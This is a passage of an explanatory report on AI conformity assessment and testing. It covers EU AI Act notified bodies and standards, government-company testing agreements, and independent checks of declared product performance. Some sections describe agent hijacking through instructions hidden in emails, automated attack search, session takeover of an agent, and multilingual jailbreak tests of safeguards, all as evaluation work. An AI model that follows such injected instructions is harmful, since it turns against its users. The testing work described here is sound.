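| Medical device or other regulated product listed in Section A of Annex I | Whoever the law on that product requires |

A company that sells a hiring tool follows a procedure called internal control. It checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses its technical documentation to assess whether the tool meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking. This is called a first-party assessment because the company does all the checking itself. The CE marking therefore doesn't show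 an employer that an outsider has tested the tool.

Biometric systems, which identify people from a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions, get more scrutiny. A company that sells software to search a crowd for particular faces, for example, can assess itself if harmonised standards cover the requirements for such a system and it applies them in full. It needs a notified body if it applies only part of a standard or if no standard exists. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the company needs a notified body for the restricted part.

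EN 18286 does not help this company avoid a notified body, because it covers the organisation and the choice depends on standards for the system itself. If the rules applied today, every biometric provider would need an outside assessor. Many will not need one once JTC 21 finishes the missing standards, so better standards could mean less independent checking of some of the most intrusive uses of AI. The EU evidently accepts a detailed standard in place of some of an assessor's work, which is reasonable only if the standard contains tests that a poor system would fail.

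The X-ray tool follows the medical device rules, under which diagnostic software normally needs assessment by a notified body. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that assessment. Some other product laws, such as those on toys and radio equipment, let manufacturers assess themselves if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. At present no manufacturer could meet that condition. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) makes clear that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

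A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

### What a notified body does

A notified body is a company or institute that a member state has designated to carry out third-party assessments. Under the AI Act's main procedure, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can see the training and test data, ask for more evidence and require further tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out suitable tests itself. As a last resort, it can request access to the trained model. After the assessment, it audits the quality management system periodically.

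The amended Article 43 also applies most of these powers to medical devices and other regulated products. For the X-ray tool, the notified body might accept the company's test report without running the tool, or it might find that the company tested only 20 sick patients and ask for a bigger test. A certificate from a notified body is therefore stronger evidence than a declaration by the company, but the hospital still has to ask whether the notified body ran its own tests or only reviewed the company's. Certificates last up to five years for regulated products and up to four for the uses in Annex III, unless the notified body suspends or withdraws them sooner.

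Providers usually choose and pay their notified body, which creates the conflict of interest common to most commercial certification. The law makes two exceptions. If police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use a biometric system, a public supervisory authority acts as the notified body. The second exception, which is new, puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of the assessment if a system needs third-party assessment and falls under the Office's supervision, for example because the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, so the provider still pays but doesn't choose the body.

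The rules for designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025. Each designation uses codes for product laws, biometric systems and types of AI technology to specify what the body may assess. A body experienced with X-ray machines would need the right technology code as well as the medical one. The Commission must publish the list of designated bodies and their permitted activities, so the company can check an assessor before hiring it.

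To prevent a shortage of assessors, the EU temporarily lets bodies that already assess products under other laws assess high-risk AI in those products. These bodies must have shown their independence, integrity and competence when they were first designated, and must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. They can submit a single application where the product law provides for one. However, assessors experienced with scanners and sterile packaging may have much less experience of how neural networks fail.

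### Common specifications

As a fallback, the Commission can write common specifications under Article 41 if CEN and CENELEC refuse its request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or fail to deal adequately with fundamental rights. Even then, it can do so only if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected within a reasonable time.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, but CMS notes that providers must follow them unless they can show that another solution protects people at least as well. Providers that use another solution must record their reasons in their quality management system. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

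The two missed deadlines probably give the Commission grounds to act on some subjects, but it has preferred to wait. It told the Ombudsman that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker to write but gives no presumption of conformity. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its guidance on which systems count as high-risk.

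A high-risk system now also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, where that law applies. There is no equivalent rule for the AI Act's accuracy requirements.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

A company can already have its AI management system certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is evidence about how the company manages AI within a stated scope, which may be the whole company or one department. Auditors look at samples of records and interview staff, then return for regular surveillance audits.

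ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for AI to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. The added rules deal in particular with the knowledge that auditors need, since an auditor used to factory paperwork may not notice that a company has tested a model on its own training data. An accreditation body can use ISO/IEC 42006 to judge whether a certifier is competent to audit AI management systems. Even after a competent audit, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no error rate and does not show that the system complies with the AI Act. The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not support Article 17 of the Act, because the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for.

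ISO management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty, which an organisation can apply to its own objectives. A six-month delay in launching the X-ray tool would be a risk in that sense. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so the delay would count as a risk only if it could harm someone. ISO/IEC 42001 helps any organisation responsibly manage the AI it makes or uses, while Article 17 is meant to make providers of high-risk systems comply with the Act.

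The difference is smaller in practice, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals and society. A company that does this well will have much of the material it needs for Article 17. But it could pass the ISO audit with a management system that gives its own interests more weight than the Act allows, and no European authority has to presume that a certified company complies with the Act.

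### A good process and a good tool

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two X-ray tools. Company A has a good quality management system that conforms to EN 18286. Its procedures require a test on at least 200 sick patients before each release, and its managers have set a minimum sensitivity of 80%. The latest version finds 168 of 200, or 84%. The company records the result, states it honestly in the instructions and releases the tool, and an auditor finds nothing wrong.

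Company B is a small firm with good engineers and few written procedures. It has no certificate and would fail an audit against EN 18286. The hospital tests both companies' tools on the same 200 sick patients from its own wards. Company A's tool again finds 168, and Company B's finds 190, or 95%.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Conforms to EN 18286 | Yes | No |
| Sick patients detected | 168 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
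| 95% Wilson interval for sensitivity | 78% to 88% | 91% to 97% |
| Expected misses per 1,000 sick patients | 160 | 50 |

On this evidence, Company B's tool is clearly better at finding the disease, assuming it does not raise far more false alarms. An audit of the two companies would have led the hospital towards the worse tool. Company A does have a well-run process, so its presumption of conformity is not false. But that process includes a threshold the company chose for itself, and 80% may be too low for this ward.

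Now suppose both companies update their software in March, and both updates contain a fault that reduces sensitivity to 75%. Company A's procedures require a test before release. In a test on 200 sick patients, its updated tool will probably detect about 150, fewer than the 160 needed to pass, so the company will most likely not release the update. Company B releases its update to the hospital without testing it. Its tool now misses 250 of every 1,000 sick patients instead of 50, and the hospital's excellent test result applies to a version it no longer uses.

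The measurement was the better guide to what the hospital was buying in February, though the audit would have been more useful for predicting what might happen in March. The hospital should want both, but the measurement is harder to replace because an audit can't show how many of the hospital's patients Company A's tool misses. The hospital can protect itself from Company B's weak procedures by refusing automatic updates and repeating the test before it accepts a new version.

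For hospitals, the AI Act will eventually require evidence about both processes and results, because Articles 9 to 15 apply alongside Article 17. As long as the only cited standard covers Article 17, companies can get the presumption of conformity only for their processes.

### The new dates, and whether to wait

The EU has given companies more time. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the main obligations for high-risk systems apply from these dates:

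| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original dates. The Commission had proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law instead sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

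The European Union said it delayed the rules because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities and assessment systems. It argued that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs sharply and risked making the rules ineffective. Countries might also have interpreted the same requirement differently. Providers of biometric systems would have had the most difficulty, because without standards they would have needed a notified body, and the system for designating those bodies was late.

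The argument is weaker for a hiring tool, whose provider assesses itself in any case. Harmonised standards make compliance easier to prove, but a provider can comply without them. A company doesn't have to wait for JTC 21 to finish its standard on bias before testing whether its tool rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. The delay also gave 16 extra months to companies that had done nothing, while those that prepared for August 2026 had spent money early. Governments and the Commission caused part of the delay by missing their deadlines, and job applicants are losing protection as a result.

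Patients lose less from the postponement than job applicants do. Medical device law already requires clinical evidence for the X-ray tool, and usually review by a notified body, while hiring tools face no comparable checks before sale. The EU therefore had good reason to give Annex III the earlier date, but also reason to delay it less.

The postponement will have effects after the delay ends, because most systems already on the market will be exempt from the new rules until their design changes significantly. If the company lawfully sells even one copy of version 3 before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that version afterwards without meeting the high-risk requirements. Every month of delay therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether they change or not. The exemption may matter less for AI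 than for lifts or toys, since AI providers update their products often, but it also gives them a reason to avoid calling an update significant.

Whether the extra time will be enough depends on when the remaining standards are published and cited. If the risk management standard is published on 30 March 2027, as forecast, and cited about three months later, as EN 18286 was, it would give a presumption of conformity from about the end of June. Providers of hiring tools would then have five months to apply it before their obligations begin.

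## How do governments develop and run AI tests together with companies?

Governments test the most advanced AI models mainly through voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. The EU's conformity assessments suit products with a defined use, such as the X-ray tool, but a government may also want to know whether a general-purpose model could help someone break into a power grid, preferably before the model goes on sale. Few countries have a law that lets officials demand a model for such a test, so they usually need the company's consent.

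### What each side needs from the other

Anyone can test a public chatbot, but this shows little about what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Suppose a tester asks 100 questions about dangerous biology. The public version refuses 90 and answers 8 of the other 10 correctly. A version without the refusals might answer 70 correctly. A government needs the second figure to judge the danger if the safeguards fail, and usually only the developer can supply the version without refusals.

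The developer also decides how many questions a tester can send, which tools the model can use and whether the tester sees the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The developer's engineers know which settings let the model perform at its best. The terms of service usually forbid attacks on the model, so an outsider who attacks it without permission risks losing access.

In return, companies get government expertise. A developer can hire biologists and security engineers, but it can't easily find out what the intelligence services know about real attackers. CAISI (now CAISSI), the US testing centre within NIST, leads a taskforce with members from the departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Companies also receive the findings privately, in time to fix problems, and can tell customers that a government has examined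 their model.

### The NIST AI Consortium

The largest of these programmes develops test methods and does not judge anyone's product. NIST founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of US-made AI. It now has six task groups:

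- one works on the zero draft on TEVV;
- one writes templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests;
- one builds tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI in use;
- one looks for gaps in evaluation science;
- one works with the intelligence community's research agency on problems such as faulty reasoning and leaks of sensitive information;
- one, restarted from the old consortium, shares methods for measuring chemical and biological risks.

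Any organisation that can contribute, including a foreign one, can apply to join the consortium, but individuals can't. Members sign a research agreement with NIST, which expects them to provide technical expertise, models, data, products, computing infrastructure or meeting space. NIST selects members from complete applications, first-come, first-served. This is simple, but it doesn't ensure a balance between developers and the people affected by their systems. Only members receive the full list of the consortium's activities.

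If the X-ray company joined, it could not advertise its tool as tested by NIST. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* give members a fixed statement to use in public, which includes the sentence "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium". Members may not go beyond that wording, though they can repost NIST's own announcements. The rule protects buyers from misleading claims. But NIST also asks members to submit drafts of any outside articles, such as opinion pieces, for review and clearance. This could discourage a member from criticising a weak method in public.

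NIST expected the work to resume in earnest in August 2026. Its public zero drafts will show outsiders some of what the consortium produces.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI does examine particular models. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and continue in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) sets out what the centre gets from two kinds of agreement:

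| Type of agreement | What it provides | Partners in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of understanding | Access to models before and after release; permission to attack them despite the terms of service; confidential sharing of results | Leading developers (three memorandums), the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's purchasing agency |
| Research or data agreement | Access to private benchmarks and to company data on the spread of AI; the right to share benchmarks that CAISI has improved | METR and SecureBio, two non-profits that evaluate AI risks; the data company Scale AI; universities; consortium members |

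The permission to attack matters for the centre's work on "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It also built a system that searches for attacks automatically by repeatedly varying the attempts that work best. A model is more robust if it takes more searching to break. CAISI found that ordinary security benchmarks often overstate how safe models are against attackers who adapt.

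By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

The public sees few of the results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports, citing The Wall Street Journal, that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports on models while the government put a new executive order into effect. NIST's list of updates nevertheless includes entries on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June and August, and an earlier evaluation of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so CAISI needed no agreement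 with their makers. A buyer can therefore learn more from CAISI about some Chinese models than about American ones whose developers cooperated.

### The unpublished US framework

The executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second route for testing models before release. It called for classified benchmarks for determining which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their ability to carry out cyberattacks. It also called for a voluntary framework under which the government and selected "trusted partners" could get access to those models up to 30 days before release. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

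A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). On 4 August, officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said the White House did not plan to publish the framework. According to the article, it was expected to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risks and intellectual property.

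Accounts differ on who was invited. Forlini's sources mentioned various smaller companies at the meeting, but Gold (2026) writes in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. Perhaps only a few of them attended.

Officials also told the companies that the voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models for now, according to two attendees cited in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This is a large gap because testing before release matters more for open-weight models. If a danger comes to light, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

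People who disagree about much else criticised the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. On 9 September more than 25 organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, sent President Trump a letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that the government may need to withhold some parts for security or confidentiality, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress also needs these to legislate.

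The letter also makes an economic argument, which Stan (2026) takes up in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A company that has read the framework can plan its release dates and security around the review, while a smaller competitor has to guess and may find out late that its model is covered.

The White House declined to comment to Axios and gave its fullest official answer during a lawsuit. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber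 Director replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them, even in part.

One record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under three exemptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Exemption 1 protects classified national security information, Exemption 3 covers information that another law keeps secret, and Exemption 5 protects privileged communications within government.

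The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train models on them, and a precise threshold for dangerous hacking ability might reveal what the government knows about attacks. But neither reason clearly applies to the names of the trusted partners or the legal authority. Exemption 5 also fits a draft order better than a finished framework that officials have already discussed with companies. A court may see the documents and disagree. For now, outsiders can't check whether the government applies the same rules to each developer.

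### The UK institute and joint evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on companies voluntarily giving it access to their models. The British government has signed memorandums with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Unlike a regulator, the institute cannot stop a release or demand that a company hand over a model.

In late 2024 the UK institute and the US centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before their release. Each ran its own tests, and they compared findings and published reports on both models. They ran another joint evaluation in 2026. A second set of tests can show whether a result depends on one team's choice of tasks. But if two teams use different tasks, their scores may differ because of the tasks and not because either team made a mistake.

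The international network of AI institutes has run joint exercises to study testing methods. In the first exercise, in November 2024, the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, use of several languages, and whether it made up answers to questions about a supplied text. They found that small differences in method, and in how a model had been optimised to run, could affect the results. A third exercise, in 2025, tested agents and again focused more on how to test them than on how they scored. The network also recommends, in its guide to automated evaluation, checking machine scores against human judgments.

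The second exercise, in early 2025, shows most clearly how testers can disagree. Singapore led it, with Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested whether the safeguards of two open-weight models worked as well in other languages as in English. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts, covering ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used the prompts to try to obtain private information, help with violent or non-violent crime, or material that would infringe intellectual property. Some prompts used "jailbreaks", tricks for getting around safeguards.

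Another language model then judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language also reviewed the answers. The model and the human reviewers did not always agree, and the model's reliability as a judge varied between languages and types of harm. The participants concluded that the human reviewers also needed clearer guidelines. For instance, an answer might begin with "I can't help with that" and then give most of the requested instructions. Without guidance on such cases, one reviewer could reasonably count this as a refusal and another as a failure.

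These disagreements can change a test's conclusion. Suppose human reviewers find that 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Telugu. If the judging model flags nearly all the unsafe answers in English but only half of those in Telugu, the automated scores will be about 10% for English and 5% for Telugu. A government that relied on those scores would conclude that the model was safer in Telugu, although the difference came entirely from the judging model.

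Translation also caused difficulties. A literal translation can make a natural request sound odd, or refer to a law or custom that doesn't exist where people speak the language. The model's answer is then weak evidence of how it would respond to a real user. Fixing this takes local speakers, which is a good reason for countries to test together even when one institute could afford all the computing.

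### Singapore's tests of applications

Singapore has focused more on the products that companies build with AI. Its government launched AI Verify in 2022. The toolkit combines software tests of properties such as fairness and robustness with a checklist of the company's processes, organised under 11 principles. A company can run the toolkit on its own system, which makes the result a first-party assessment. Like the general standards, AI Verify sets no pass mark.

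In February 2025, Singapore's government and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it had set up, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. They reported in May that 17 organisations had worked with 16 testers. Participants included Changi General Hospital and the bank Standard Chartered.

The pilot produced four main lessons:

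- Test what matters in the particular setting. A hospital that summarises medical records should worry more about a missing diagnosis than about rude language.
- Don't expect suitable test data to exist already. Testers often had to create cases, because few organisations keep a set of realistic inputs with agreed correct answers.
- Look inside the application. If a tool first searches a set of documents and then writes an answer, testing only the answer won't show which step went wrong.
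- Use language models as judges with care, and check them against people.

As the first two lessons show, the pairing was useful because the testing firm knows how to measure errors and the hospital knows which ones hurt patients. The hospital also helps to define the test. That is sensible when it is buying the tool and wants to find faults, but riskier when an organisation helps to define the test for a tool it built itself and hopes for a good report.

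The published case studies give more detail about methods than about scores, so they are more useful to future testers than to future buyers. This emphasis may have been necessary to get 17 organisations to take part. Singapore followed the pilot with a continuing "sandbox" in July 2025, in which deployers and testers can keep working together.

### China's evaluations

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024. It works with an industry alliance, which helps it attract companies. For the 2026 round, companies could register their models for tests in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. The tests cover models,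 development platforms, applications, infrastructure and security tools that use AI. Some assess the security of models that write code and the safety of AI on smartphones.

CAICT's best-documented round was in July 2025, when it rated 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek.

| Risk rating | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
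| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

CAICT deserves credit for reporting that 11 of the 15 models were at medium or high risk. But most of the results are anonymous, which makes them hard for a buyer to use. Only four models got one of the two better ratings, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been at medium or high risk. The totals don't show which ones, or whether either high-risk model was Alibaba's.

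Anonymity also makes trends difficult to interpret. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 had a 200% higher rate of harmful output when testers tried to provoke it. That could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%, and readers can't check because CAICT didn't name the model. CAICT has been more open about DeepSeek's R1. With the financial technology company Ant Group, it found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, which a check of the final answers alone could have missed.

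Anonymous results may persuade more companies to register, and researchers can still use them to learn which kinds of failure are common. A certificate scheme tends to encourage naming, because companies want their names attached to good results. If CAICT names the models that earn certificates and hides those that do badly, the public will think the industry performs better than it does, even if every test is sound.

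### Does cooperation give companies control of the test?

Cooperation helps testers find problems that outsiders would miss. In 2025 CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Combined with another technique, the weaknesses let an attacker take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Without the company's help, a tester might have taken far longer to find the flaws and had nobody to report them to who could act so quickly.

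A company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement, for example by refusing the next test if it dislikes the last one. It can also choose which version to submit and how much time to allow. CAISI chooses its own questions and attacks, but under the agreements it depends on the developer for access, so its measurements are only partly independent.

The tester's interests also matter. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main contact in the US government and must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. An organisation with those duties can still measure accurately, but it has reasons to avoid embarrassing the companies it works with, and confidential results make it hard for outsiders to tell whether it is shielding them.

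In the United States, however, companies may not be entirely free to refuse, even when cooperation is called voluntary. In June 2026 the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on security before the models returned. Later that month OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calls this a system of "soft compliance," in which a developer cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

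If Ji is right, the worry about company control is too simple for the US case. The government has considerable power over developers, but no published criteria limit how it uses that power. The government could be too lenient with a favoured company or too harsh with a rival, and outsiders would have trouble telling either from a fair decision. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators raised a similar concern when they asked the White House for its evaluation criteria and questioned the basis for the restrictions on Anthropic.

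Governments can partly avoid the access problem by testing open-weight models. They can download a model, test it for as long as they like and publish what they find. But they do this after the model's release and without the developer's advice. These tests also don't cover the filters and monitoring that a company adds when it runs a model on its own servers, which may provide most of the public's protection against misuse.

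The law can also compel access. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code, if the Commission has insufficient information or suspects a serious risk. A company that refused could face a fine. These powers would stop a developer from avoiding an unwelcome test, but they would not make its engineers volunteer what they know about the model's weak points, so a regulator would still benefit from the company's cooperation.

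## How far does the declared performance of AI products hold up under independent testing?

Some declared figures hold up, but others fall far short. One company's sepsis alert did much worse in an outside test than the company had reported, but the second version did about as well as the company claimed. Another seller advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but it was right only about half the time on ordinary writing. Most of the gaps described here arose because the maker and the tester used different cases, definitions or settings.

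A hospital or police force that has bought such a product can run it on its own cases, without special access from the maker.

### A sepsis alert and its successor

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released a tool that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from the record and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

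Epic reported an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect tool gives 1.

University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction tool on nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, and measured an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. Only 12% of its alerts were right, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that, at a setting within Epic's recommended range, the tool flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis.

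Much of the gap probably came from the labels, the record of who had sepsis and when. Epic had used billing codes to identify cases, and hospitals differ in how they bill. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, which were also among the tool's inputs. With labels like this, a tool can score well by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team therefore removed alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Other tools have similar problems. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a review of tools for intensive care, describes many supposed predictors that rely on signs from close to the onset of sepsis, which may inflate their scores.

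Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, which would suit a rapid response team but not ordinary ward staff, and that each hospital has to tune the tool first. It added that in real use the tool would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The low threshold is a fair explanation for the false alarms, though a higher one would have missed even more cases. It doesn't explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of sepsis that meant little to hospitals or patients.

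Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It addressed earlier criticisms of the method and let hospitals tune the model on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits. For each site, the last column of the table uses the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases there.

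| Health system | Visits | AUROC | Visits with sepsis | Flagged visits that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 32,642 | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 36,211 | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 54,420 | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 103,818 | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

Epic's claim held. One site's result was 0.01 below the claimed range, and two were above it. The researchers also found no sign that the tool worked disproportionately badly for any age group, sex or ethnic group.

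Weaknesses in the study could make the tool look better than it is. Staff were already receiving its alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. However, sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals switched versions, so the effect was probably small. A larger problem is that, on Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the tool's scores are unreliable in those cases. At Michigan these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases, so a setting that caught 60% of the remaining cases caught only about 42% of the total.

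Measured performance also depends on how researchers count successes, because the tool produces a new score every 15 minutes. In the table, a visit counts as a success if the tool raised an alert at any time before sepsis began. When Wong and colleagues assessed each alert separately, only 2% to 4% came within four hours of sepsis. A nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside now would care more about the second measure.

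The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four health systems. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that earlier outside tests ranged more widely, from 0.47 to 0.83. Michigan's 0.63 therefore gave Michigan good reason to distrust the tool, but another hospital could have got a result close to Epic's.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

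MetroHealth had the best AUROC of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon. Sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, and when a condition is rarer, there are more patients without it who can trigger false alarms.

A simpler example shows how strong this effect can be. A tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

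| | Half the patients are sick | One in 20 is sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 500 | 50 |
| Sick patients flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 90% | 32% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. If p is the prevalence, or the share of patients who are sick, the general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

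The tool performs equally well in both hospitals, with an overall accuracy of 90%, but two out of three alerts in the second hospital are false. A company that tests its product on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can therefore declare a true figure that misleads most buyers. A buyer who knows the sensitivity, the specificity and the local prevalence can calculate what share of alerts will be false before buying the product.

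That calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place, but they often vary. Wong and colleagues think the sepsis tool works better on patients who arrive with sepsis than on those who develop it in hospital, whose illness tends to be more complicated. Michigan and Oregon, which treat many complex cases, had the lower AUROCs. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

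Prevalence can be far lower outside hospitals. In a 2026 trial on London's railways, police scanned more than 500,000 faces for wanted people. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports one false match and no arrests that came directly from the technology. The false alarm rate was tiny, but if the cameras had also found one wanted person, half of the alerts would have been wrong. The trial is also poor evidence of how well the system finds wanted people, since it isn't clear how many walked past.

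### A text detector that worked on one kind of text

Workado, an American company, sold a tool that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed that the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text. Tossing a coin would give the right answer about 50% of the time.

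The FTC's explanation was that the tool's training data did not match its advertised use. Workado had told customers that it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing. The tool might have worked reasonably well for a university, but Workado was selling it to people who wanted to check web articles.

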